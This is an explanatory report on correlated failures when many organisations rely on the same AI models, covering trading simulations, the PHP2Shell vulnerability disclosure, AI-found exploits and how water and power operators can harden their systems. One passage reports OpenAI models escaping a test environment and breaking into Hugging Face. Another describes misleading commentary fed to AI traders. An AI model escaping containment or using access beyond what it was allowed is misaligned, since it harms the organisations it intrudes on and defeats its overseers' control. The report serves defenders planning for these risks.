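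Ross and colleagues divide each trade into two parts. One responds to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value, which pushes the price toward that value. The other covers everything else, such as reactions to recent price movements or to news. These remaining parts cancel out as the number of traders grows if they are independent, but if they are correlated, the r·s² term in the formula for averaging remains no matter how many traders there are.

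To measure the correlation, the team gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left across all 21 pairs. Combining more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half of the 0.021 for a single model. Pairs with higher scores on general ability tests were significantly more correlated. Sharing a provider made no significant difference (p = 0.39 with one ability measure and 0.28 with another). Ross and colleagues conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main cause of correlation.

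The data don't fully support that conclusion. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four providers. Any seven of these include only three pairs from the same provider, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect of sharing a provider. The 21 pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so they provide weaker evidence for the link with ability than 21 independent pairs would. The correlated remainder is not necessarily error, either. Capable models may react to a price trend in the same way because that reaction is sensible.

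The team then built a market that ran for 100 rounds, with a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. As AI traders replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely, so acting alike was an advantage when the models had accurate information. With only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, which scores highest of the three on general tests, did worst because it traded most cautiously.

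In a further test, every AI trader received the same eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25–30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of noise traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, Haiku's 54% and Gemini's 68%, compared with 100% for all three when the commentary was neutral. Adding more AI traders increased the error because they had all read the same false claim.

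Ross and colleagues knew the true value and could change one condition at a time, which nobody can do in a real market. Their simulation can therefore show how this kind of failure happens, but not how often real firms would fail in this way or how much they would lose. Real firms add their own data, instructions, risk limits and staff, trade many assets, and may stop trusting a source that has misled them. The simulated traders also started with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times, which made them act more alike. Each market contained only one AI model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false story better.

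Evidence about real organisations would have to come from their own records. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, discusses "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. It recommends testing in stages, beginning with simulations and adding data from actual use as the agents gain more freedom to cause harm. If the simulation results don't match the data from actual use, the simulation has probably left out something important.

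### What a second model does buy

A second supplier is most useful when the first one's service stops, because the backup then only has to be running, even if it makes the same errors as the first model. It probably will be running unless the two suppliers share a cloud or data centre. Using several models also protects against one unusually bad choice, as when groups of three programs outvoted the one that failed 10,469 tests.

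Using several AI models gives partial protection against shared errors, and the amount varies greatly from pair to pair. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, votes among three programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash captured 59% of the gain expected if errors were independent, well above the average of 43%. Votes among five programs from another pair, both weak models, did worse than those models did on their own. An organisation can tell little from the suppliers' names about which kind of pair it has bought. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, that companies train on overlapping public data, build on common base models and use the same tests.

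### Checks that fail differently

A crude check that doesn't rely on a language model can catch more errors than a second model. In the earlier example, two models are each wrong 10% of the time and share half their errors. If one checks the other, errors get through in the 5.3% of cases where both are wrong. A simple rule that misses 40% of errors, independently of the model it checks, lets errors through in only 4% of cases. The rule must not raise so many false alarms that staff begin to ignore it.

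Such a check might be a fixed maximum dose in a hospital's prescribing software or a program that tests whether a payment file adds up. For software, Ghanem recommends conventional code analysers and formal proofs because they do not depend on what a model classifies as normal. But an analyser finds only the kinds of fault its designers wrote it to find, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

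Physical limits need even less judgement. A mechanical stop on a pump's speed works whether the bad command came from a faulty model, an attacker or a tired operator. But the limit has to be outside the AI system's control. If an agent can change the maximum speed in a settings file, the same error could affect both the command and the limit.

Some older systems run two different programs side by side and enter a safe state when they disagree, instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe this design in the wing flap and slat controls of the Airbus A310. If the two programs' outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects and the crew use backup procedures. On Swedish railways, disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. This approach works where stopping is safe, which it may not be for a ventilator or a water supply. It also can't catch an error that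 both programs make.

People do not learn the way language models do, so human reviewers' errors should overlap less with a model's, but this advantage is easy to lose. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the answer. Reviewers also need regular practice without the model and enough time to do the work.

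### Measuring correlation before relying on a backup

An organisation can measure how often two models fail together by testing both on the same cases from its own work, where it knows the correct answers, and counting the errors each makes and the cases both get wrong. Suppose the main model fails on 60 of 1,000 cases and the backup fails on 80. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 60 × 80 / 1,000, or about 5 cases. If both actually fail on 30, joint failures are about six times as common as they would be with independent errors, and the backup misses half of the main model's errors. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether the backup is worth having as a check.

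The organisation should also record whether the models gave the same wrong answer, since different wrong answers at least show that something is wrong. It should report each type of case separately, because mixing easy and hard cases creates correlation by itself. Two models may be nearly independent on routine invoices but fail together on unusual ones. When errors are rare, the test must be large. If each model fails on ten cases in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a joint failure would be expected in about one such test out of ten, so finding none is very weak evidence of independence.

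When three or more models are used, comparing them in pairs does not show how often they all fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time and no pair's errors are correlated, all three could fail together on anywhere from none to a quarter of cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore recommends directly counting how often every model is wrong on the same question. On a mathematics test, all the models failed together on 5.2% of questions. They never all failed together on 130 graduate-level science questions, but with so few questions the true rate could be as high as 3%.

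Contradictions can reveal some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same statement with "larger". If two models each accept both statements, both have accepted the false one, so they share an error. This check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks just like a confident correct answer.

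Results from any of these tests apply only to the model versions tested. Ghanem advises repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. An organisation that uses hosted models can do this only if each supplier announces its changes.

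## How can misuse of one AI capability threaten everyone who runs the same software?

Organisations that use different AI suppliers, or no AI at all, still largely depend on the same few operating systems and programming languages, and on the same free libraries (ready-made code that programmers build into their own products). A vulnerability in one of these exposes everyone who runs it, and buying AI from several suppliers does not reduce that exposure.

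About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP, the language at the centre of the October 2026 emergency, according to figures cited in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). PHP is also built into equipment that most people wouldn't think of as a website. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) lists affected products from Cisco and Oracle, including one that routes signalling messages in telephone networks. Five days after the patch, Oracle was still adding products to its list and Cisco was still checking others, so their customers could not yet know everything they had to fix.

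Finding a flaw costs the same whether ten or ten million organisations run the software. If an attacker gains $100 from each victim and attacking each one costs almost nothing, a flaw that costs $100,000 to find is profitable only with more than 1,000 victims. If AI cuts the cost of finding it to $200, three victims are enough. Cheaper discovery therefore endangers popular software and also gives attackers a reason to study specialised programs that only a few dozen waterworks use.

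### The race from discovery to installation

Researchers who find a vulnerability usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the program's maintainers privately and the public only once a fix is ready or a deadline passes. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced such a policy for flaws the company finds in other people's software, because the company expected more capable AI to make the practice necessary. The process has five steps, and attackers can take advantage of each one.

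| Step | What defenders do | What can go wrong | How AI helps attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find the flaw and judge how serious it is | An attacker finds it first | They can search more code at less cost |
| Private report | Tell the maintainers in confidence | Someone leaks it | A small hint may be enough to find the flaw |
| Patch | Write and test a fix | The fix is slow or incomplete | They can look for ways around the fix |
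| Publication | Release the patch and a warning | Attackers learn of the flaw too | They can work backwards from the patch |
| Installation | Update every affected machine | Some operators are late or never update | They can scan for and attack the stragglers sooner |

The riskiest moment is when a patch is published, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the patched one, see what the maintainers changed, and work backwards to the flaw. This is especially easy with open-source software because both versions are public. Writing a working exploit for the flaw used to require scarce skill and often a lot of time, but AI shortens this step.

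A simple calculation shows what the lost time is worth. Suppose that each week operators patch half of the machines that are still exposed.

| Time from patch to working exploit | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6% |
| 2 weeks | 25% |
| 1 day | 91% |
| 3 hours | 99% |

Nearly all of the damage comes from cutting the time attackers need to produce an exploit from weeks to a day. Attackers gain little from going faster than that, and the outcome then depends on how quickly defenders patch. If operators patched half of the exposed machines each day instead of each week, an attacker with an exploit after one day would find 50% of them exposed instead of 91%. Defenders can also act before publication by warning a few organisations that can block attacks for everyone else, as OpenAI and its partners tried with PHP.

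### Two months of private preparation

The PHP discovery came out of a programme that OpenAI started in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), describes pairing the company's most capable models for cybersecurity with human experts, who review each finding before it goes to the maintainers of open-source software. Many maintainers were already struggling to handle a growing number of reports with no extra time.

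In August, researchers at Calif, a Californian security firm, used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found that flaw and a second one. Either could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Security companies later named the pair PHP2Shell.

Wiz's researchers, quoted in Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), say the flaws had existed for decades, but that proving an attacker could use them took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve." Wiz credits frontier models with making this easier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that AI-assisted researchers needed two weeks to turn a bug that had stumped human developers into working exploits. Defenders had reason to hurry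 because two teams had found the same flaw, and a third team to find it might be hostile.

Over the next two months, PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while OpenAI led a coalition to prepare for their release. OpenAI's 21 October account, *Patch the Planet*, names Wiz and Cloudflare among the partners that helped prepare protections in advance. Web traffic for a great many sites passes through Cloudflare's network, and the company can filter out requests that look like an attack before they reach a customer's server. A single new rule therefore protects customers who have not yet patched. Such a filter can miss an attack in an unfamiliar form, and it does not protect servers outside the provider's network.

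### The days around publication

The coalition planned to publish the flaws and the patches together on 21 October. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) explains that the companies wanted no gap between the two because current models can produce exploits so quickly. Attackers got ahead of them anyway. The timeline below, in UTC, draws on Poireault, Krebs on Security, VirusTotal (2026) and *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) by CrowdSec, which sells protective filters.

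| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October | PHP's team announces an emergency release for the next day, and a user of the forum Hacker News leaks details |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys record new attempts, which continue until about 08:00 |
| 03:02 | Cloudflare switches on its filter |
| 10:13 | CrowdSec releases a filter based on the leaked details |
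| 13:34 | The official records describing the flaws become public |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

The attempt on 17 October is the most worrying entry because it came three days before the leak on Hacker News. It arrived through a commercial anonymising network, so Amazon suspected an attacker rather than a researcher. Amazon could not tell how the sender had learned of the flaws. Someone with advance knowledge may have passed it on, or the sender may have found the flaws independently, perhaps with AI. In the next emergency, the first explanation would favour telling fewer people, and the second would favour publishing sooner.

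OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon's evidence is consistent with that, since AI found the flaws in August and the evidence of attackers knowing about them dates from October. But attackers already knew about the flaws by the time the patches arrived.

Hostile traffic rose steeply after publication. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and then millions. CrowdSec's data from the first five days suggest that most senders were only testing. Known methods of using the flaws need several requests to the same server, but half of the 1,187 internet addresses CrowdSec recorded sent a single request, and only 24 sent ten or more to one server.

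CrowdSec also noticed that 405 of the addresses appeared within five hours on 22 October, and that 72% of these had recently attacked a different web flaw. Its analysts concluded that one existing fleet of machines had switched targets in a morning. Criminals who already have such a fleet need only a working exploit to attack a newly public flaw.

### Sites that went dark as a precaution

Most of the disruption the public noticed came from defenders taking their own sites offline. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) reports that the FBI advised operators to do this if they could not update their websites immediately. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called temporary suspension an effective way to reduce risk. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that dozens of sites in the United States, Britain and elsewhere briefly went offline.

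French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took sites down. The British government said that some limited services might be unavailable but no large critical service was affected. Japanese ministries took parts of some websites offline "just to be safe", said the chief cabinet secretary, who had received no reports of damage from attacks.

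A few other disruptions that week are harder to classify. Finland's government said it had resolved the disruption to its website but was still restoring missing content. Osaka prefecture blamed a "system failure" for the loss of its translation service. Neither statement establishes that hackers were responsible.

Going offline makes sense for a site that mostly publishes information, because a day's outage does less harm than a stolen database. It is harder to justify for a site that patients use to order medicine or residents use to report gas leaks. The advice also caused a correlated failure, because many public bodies took their sites down on the same day even without an attack.

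### Confirmed break-ins

Evidence of successful attacks accumulated slowly, and some of it was later retracted. On 23 October, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) reported that dozens of experts knew of no successful attempt. The security firm Sophos had announced a successful attack and then withdrawn the claim. Two days later, the research team Unit 42 also retracted a report linking a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws. The team had seen an intruder inside a vulnerable PHP application but could not confirm that the flaws had let the intruder in.

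The main obstacle for attackers was a standard protection that makes this type of flaw harder to exploit. Many of the exploits circulating online worked only on test machines, where the protection was off or the settings were unusual. VulnCheck, another security firm, privately developed a way past the protection and said that doing so was "far from trivial". Experts therefore thought the protection would only delay attackers.

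The delay was short. On 24 October a researcher at the AI company Perplexity reported that attackers had run commands on several decoy servers. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CISA gave federal agencies until that Thursday to act. Also on 26 October, CrowdSec wrote that it still knew of no publicly confirmed victim. CISA's listing and CrowdSec's statement are compatible, because a break-in on a decoy proves that an exploit works without harming anyone.

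Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported real victims. It said that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, attacked targets in four countries and breached a network connected to the US government. Firewalls guard the entrance to a network, so taking one over can be worth more to an attacker than defacing a thousand websites. This looks like a selective operation by a skilled group and is far from the mass compromise that Wiz had thought likely.

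### Servers that stayed exposed

By 22 October, the day after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million, or about 2% of the total, on a fixed one. Many operators were still testing the patch then, so the count is weak evidence of how many updated later.

A large share of servers could not install an official patch because PHP's maintainers fixed only versions 8.2 and later. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, estimates that about three in four PHP services that disclose their version run 8.1 or older. Their owners had to upgrade PHP, which can mean rewriting parts of the site, or find a supplier who had adapted the fix. Adapted copies may still display the old version number, so counts based on version numbers somewhat overstate the danger. Filters like Cloudflare's also protect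 some servers that look exposed in a scan.

Organisations' ability to respond also varied with their size. Justin Timothy of GuidePoint Security told Alspach that very large organisations were patching immediately, while small and medium-sized firms without a security budget would suffer most. A small supplier to a hospital or a power company may well be among the slower firms.

Even prompt patching did not end the threat. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that reopened the attack route the October patches were supposed to close.

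### Judging the disclosure

Krazit says the process was in some ways a model for cooperation between researchers and AI companies, but broke down "at the moment of truth". That seems fair. The preparation produced tested patches for every supported version on the promised day, and Cloudflare's filter was running eleven hours before the patches came out. Without the two months of secrecy, attackers and maintainers would have started at the same time. It is unclear how much harm this prevented, because the difficulty of writing a reliable exploit also held attackers back.

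The weakness at the end was partly inherent, because protecting more servers in advance means telling more organisations, and each of them may leak. If every organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred. The benefit grows more slowly, because the first organisations told will be network and hosting companies that can each protect many sites, while later ones will mostly protect themselves. It therefore makes sense to tell a few big providers early and everyone else late.

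OpenAI's own proposal follows roughly this logic. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages that the company drew from the PHP response:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write a fix and test it, partly by asking frontier models to find ways around it.
2. Organisations that can protect others, such as software distributors, hosting companies and security firms, get a head start.
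3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included CISA and two White House bodies.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers inform a wider circle of distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and keep helping while operators install it.

Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on how many others it protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. The maintainers have the final say. Everyone involved would reconsider the disclosure date if the flaw leaked, attackers began to use it, a public patch revealed it or work on the fix stalled.

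The plan is sensible, but the PHP case was a harder test of it than the list suggests. Two of the conditions for changing the date were met before the release, one on 17 October and the other on 20 October. A warning helps only if whoever sees the attack recognizes it and knows whom to tell, and Amazon published its finding about the 17 October attempt only after the patches were out. The flaw reported in November also shows that the first stage, in which models search for related weaknesses, can miss some.

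OpenAI leaves several questions open, including how long the secret period should last and how to repair old versions that no longer receive updates. A long period gives maintainers time, but also gives other people with similar models time to find the same flaw. OpenAI expects such discoveries to "increase sharply in the coming months", so maintainers may soon have to run several of these operations at once. The company also imagines a permanent system that scans the whole internet and either warns the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the sites itself. Automatic patching would reach the small firms that now patch last, but a single system with permission to change millions of servers would be a common-mode risk like CrowdStrike's sensor.

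### The Java flaw and what models can now do

Less than a month after the PHP release, Calif published another critical flaw, in Java, a language that banks, airlines and telephone companies use heavily. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that a Calif researcher found the flaw in an hour and had a working exploit two hours later, and that the AI cost less than $200. He had originally been working on an attack on a phone maker's product. By Calif's count, the affected software runs at 90% of Fortune 500 companies.

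Otto (2026) explains in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that the faulty code was an optimisation that came with every copy of Java, although few programs need it. Organisations therefore shared a weakness in a feature that most of them never used. Oracle released a patch on 17 November, the day Calif published, in an update that covered 652 flaws. Calif held back the exploits for particular products to give users time to upgrade. The flaw affects only some types of processor, and no single exploit works everywhere. Nobody had reported an attack by the evening of 17 November.

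The $200 covers only the computing for a successful search. It leaves out the researcher's salary and any searches that found nothing, so a beginner could not count on finding a flaw in Java for that amount. But according to Calif, the AI agents also built most of the chains of steps needed to attack particular products, almost on their own. A skilled person with such a model can now do in an afternoon what took the PHP researchers two weeks, although the two problems were not equally hard.

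Case histories like these record successes and leave out failures. Evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, get a fuller picture by testing models on simulated networks and recording how far each attempt gets. Many of the PHP exploits worked on test machines but failed on ordinary servers because of one standard protection, so a high score means more if the simulated machines have their normal defences switched on and someone is trying to stop the intruder. A low score is less reassuring than it appears, because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may still produce an exploit that attackers then copy and use everywhere.

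## What can operators of essential services do before powerful models are widely available?

Most operators of power grids, waterworks and hospitals run software that other people wrote and depend on those people to fix it. By 22 May 2026, scans with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found 1,587 confirmed serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, notes that Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of these to maintainers, who had patched only 75. Several maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they lacked the capacity to design more fixes.

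Operators then have to install the finished patch. Attackers now start using a flaw less than a day after its publication on average, according to figures Aspen Digital cites. The median time to fully fix the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as under attack has risen from 32 to 43 days. Operators will therefore spend weeks running software with flaws that attackers already know how to use, and their defences have to work during that time.

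### Controls that do not depend on a patch

A barrier between two networks hinders intruders whichever flaw they used to get in, whereas a patch closes only one flaw. Suppose an office network has 50 unpatched flaws, and each gives attackers a 1% chance of breaking in during a given month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. Patching ten of the flaws lowers it to 33%. A barrier that stops nine in ten intruders from crossing into the control network doesn't protect the office, but it cuts the chance that someone reaches the control network to about 5%, even with all 50 flaws unpatched. If attackers learn of 50 more such flaws and none are patched, the chance of an office break-in rises to 63%, while the chance of reaching the control network stays just under 10%.

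Staff can also build the barrier before anyone knows what the next flaw will be. But most barriers, unlike a cable that staff can unplug, contain software that may have flaws too. The hackers who exploited the PHP flaws in October 2026 reportedly took over 24 firewalls, and a flaw in a popular firewall weakens every network that relies on it.

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, issued a joint call to company leaders. Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), says organisations have months, not years, to act. It asks them to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with equipment that no longer receives updates, restrict who can reach critical systems, and prepare for break-ins on the assumption that some will succeed. Of these measures, only faster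 patching depends on someone else finishing a patch. The agencies admit that none of the advice is new. They say slow patching is most dangerous in operational systems with long update cycles.

### Why a pumping station is harder to harden than an office

Office computers can restart overnight to install a patch, but restarting a computer that controls a pump may stop the pump, so engineers patch these computers during planned shutdowns. If a plant shuts down every six months, the wait between a patch's publication and the next shutdown averages three months.

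The equipment also lasts much longer. *CI Fortify* (2025), a guide from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes plants with old devices, outdated communication methods and slow replacement. Many operators have long engineering contracts that weren't written with cyber security in mind. A utility may know which controller to replace but have to wait for a contract to expire. One advantage of older plants is that they often still have hand valves and local gauges, which newer plants may lack.

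Safety certification gives engineers another reason to leave a working system alone. An assessor may have approved a safety controller with one particular version of its software, so a patch can mean repeating part of the assessment. Adding AI raises the same difficulty. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by CISA with eight other agencies from seven countries, warns that AI systems may respond too slowly for industrial plants or fail to meet their safety standards. It adds that most technical standards for AI are aimed at office systems.

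Staff shortages also limit what operators can do. At a small utility, the only engineer who understands the control system may also have to keep it running, so any hour spent on hardening takes time from that job. CSIS, an American think tank, argues in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that municipal water and electricity systems need both money and outside expertise, and that attackers may far outpace defenders until new defences are in place.

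### The order of work

| Measure | Correlated failure it addresses | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List dependencies | Services that look separate stop together because they share a supplier | Staff time and awkward talks with suppliers | The list is out of date or covers only direct suppliers |
| 2. Rank services by harm | Many systems need repair at once | Some services must wait | A low-ranked system turns out to support a vital one |
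| 3. Separate networks | One flaw or stolen password opens many systems | Duplicate equipment and more manual work | A forgotten connection remains |
| 4. Limit what AI can change | A shared model sends many plants the same bad command | Lost efficiency | The command is wrong but within the limits |
| 5. Build and rehearse a fallback | A shared AI service or cloud stops | Training and extra staff | Skills fade, or the fallback needs the supplier that failed |
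| 6. Keep clean backups | One attack or update corrupts many machines | Spare equipment and time for tests | The intruder is in the backup too |

The order matters because each step uses information from the earlier ones. An operator that buys firewalls before listing its connections will probably put some of the firewalls in the wrong place.

### Finding the dependencies and ranking the services

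AI makes the list harder to compile because it can be built into other products. Some industrial devices now include AI that may need an internet connection to work, and a supplier can add more in an update. CISA advises operators to write their questions into contracts. They should ask where AI sits in a product, who hosts the model, whether the product works without the internet, and whether the operator can switch the AI off. They should also require a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components, and a warning if the supplier finds that its AI can give improper advice.

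The answers may still not go far enough down the supply chain to reveal shared dependencies. Before the outages of September 2026, a careful buyer could have listed Anthropic and SpaceXAI as two suppliers without learning that both used the same data centre in Memphis. Tracing every chain to its end is impractical, because a utility with 30 suppliers, each with 30 of its own, has up to 900 companies to investigate at the second level alone. It makes more sense to trace chains deeply only for the services that matter most, so operators need a rough ranking of services early on and should correct it as the list grows.

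*CI Fortify* (July 2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's sequel on isolating vital systems, starts the ranking with the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service. The operator then identifies its critical customers, such as military bases and other lifeline services, and uses their needs to set a delivery target in physical units, such as megawatts or millions of gallons of water a day. How soon harm begins matters as much as how bad it gets. A water company can lose its billing system for a month with little danger, but a failure in disinfection becomes urgent within hours.

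### Separating networks and being able to disconnect them

The directorate distinguishes physical separation, where two networks share no active equipment, from isolation, which is the ability to cut one of them off and keep it working. An operator needs separation to achieve isolation, but shared services that staff rarely think about can still prevent it. Control systems often rely on the office network to check passwords, store backups or synchronize clocks. They lose those services when the office network goes down or staff disconnect it to stop an intruder.

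In 2021, attackers broke into the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest pipeline for refined fuel in the United States. The company shut down all 8,850 km of pipeline as a precaution, and the US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. If the company had been able to isolate the pipeline's controls and keep pumping, it might have avoided most of the shortages.

Operators can disconnect in stages. In an example from the directorate and its partners, a fictional electricity transmission company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from within its own sites, then all links between office and control systems, then the less important links to other grid companies, and finally everything else. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage. Many operators might choose the same trigger, such as a government warning, and then cut their links to each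 other on the same day. The directorate advises operators to work through their mutual dependencies with their neighbours beforehand.

Full separation is not always possible. A water company with pumping stations across a whole county may have to use a telephone company's lines. It should assume those lines are compromised, encrypt everything sent over them with a dedicated device, and plan for losing the connection. For as long as a plant is isolated, staff also have to move data by hand that used to move automatically between systems, and the plant's suppliers can't provide remote support.

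### Limits on AI control

CISA's advice on AI depends on what the system can do. Predictive models already help operators spot failing equipment, often using data that leaves the control network, and their errors usually cause financial losses rather than deaths. For systems that act directly on equipment, CISA recommends keeping a person involved in decisions, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them." It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in critical infrastructure.

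Operators should also define a safe range for each device and the conditions under which control returns to ordinary automation or to a person. If the same faulty model runs in 50 plants, each plant's limits can stop commands outside the safe range, even before anyone notices that the plants share a fault. The limits protect less against commands that are wrong but within the range.

Using AI only to raise alarms is safer, but it can still cause harm. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a tool checks 500 devices a day, catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy devices. If a real fault occurs once every 50 days, the tool raises about 250 false alarms for each real fault, and staff would soon stop checking its alarms.

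### Fallbacks that last, and backups that are clean

A fallback may need to last anywhere from hours to months. The AI outages of September 2026 were over within hours, but the US government's export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models lasted 18 days in June 2026. Aspen Digital argues that organisations now have to plan for losing access to frontier models. The Australian Signals Directorate sets a much longer target of keeping critical services running in isolation for three months. That target is meant for a serious conflict, but a plant that meets it can also keep running if it loses an AI supplier.

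CISA announced a similar initiative in May 2026. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that the agency wants operators to manage without reliable telecommunications, internet access or suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, adds that operators should assume intruders may already be inside their systems. The initiative is not binding, but the firm expects that ignoring it will count against operators in later lawsuits or insurance disputes.

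Defenders who use AI to respond to attacks also need a fallback model. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and data. Hugging Face asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the break-in, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines instead. An operator that discovers such a restriction during an attack may not have time to obtain and test a replacement.

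Manual operation is the most independent fallback, but people who rarely run equipment by hand lose the skill. CISA lists this among the risks of relying on AI. Outside engineers, fuel and chemicals will also be scarce in a crisis, so under the Australian guidance, operators should remove outside dependencies from at least the first stage of recovery.

Isolation does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so operators also need to be able to rebuild their systems. This requires offline copies of each device's software, settings and procedures, and spare equipment close to where it will be needed. If an intruder stays hidden for 60 days and the operator keeps backups for only 30, every copy contains the intruder's changes. Keeping a few much older copies costs little, although staff who restore from one will have to redo the legitimate changes made since then.

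### A water utility with an AI dosing tool

Imagine a regional utility that supplies 100,000 people from one treatment plant, which adds chlorine to kill germs. Too little chlorine can let disease spread, and too much makes the water harmful. An AI tool from the pump supplier reads the plant's sensors, predicts how much chlorine the water needs and sends the pump controller a new dose setting every five minutes.

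The engineers first ask the supplier how the tool works. They learn that it runs in a commercial cloud, that 60 other utilities use it, and that a recent update added a language model to explain alarms. Staff sign in to it through the same system as their office email. One bad update could therefore affect 61 water supplies at once, and an attack on the email system could lock operators out of the dosing screen. The utility ranks dosing, pumping and water pressure highest, and billing near the bottom.

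Separating the networks is difficult because a cloud tool that sets the dose every five minutes needs permanent access to the control network. CISA prefers designs that let data out of that network but give outside systems no permanent access. The supplier doesn't offer a version of the tool that runs on a computer inside the plant, so the engineers send sensor data out through a one-way link, and the tool now proposes a dose once an hour on a separate screen. An operator accepts or rejects it and enters the figure by hand. Between entries, a simple controller adjusts the pump to the flow of water. The utility gives up some of the chemical savings it bought the tool for.

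The engineers next set the controller to accept only doses between 1 and 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre, whoever enters them. In case the controller fails, they also fit a pump that physically cannot deliver more than 4 kg of chlorine an hour. At full speed, this pump would add 4 milligrams per litre at the daytime flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, but 10 milligrams per litre at night, when the flow drops to 400 cubic metres. The engineers therefore add a second chlorine sensor, wired directly to a switch that stops the pump if the reading is too high.

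With the chlorine stopped, the plant would send out untreated water, so the same switch also closes the valve between the plant and its storage tank. A full tank holds 6,000 cubic metres of treated water, which gives the operators six hours at daytime demand to fix the problem.

None of these limits would catch a dose of 1 milligram per litre on a day when warm, dirty water needs 2. To catch that error, staff test a sample by hand on every shift. CISA recommends training staff to make this kind of check, comparing an AI system's output with other instruments or their own senses.

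To run without the tool, operators use a printed chart that gives the pump setting for each flow. For a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, the pump must deliver 2 kg of chlorine an hour by day and 0.8 kg at night. Operators also test the water every hour instead of once a shift. If each test takes 15 minutes, testing takes six hours of work a day, or 540 hours over a three-month isolation. The utility has to decide beforehand which other work will stop to make room for it.

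The drill has four stages:

1. For a week, the tool's proposals stay hidden. Operators choose the dose themselves and compare the two afterwards.
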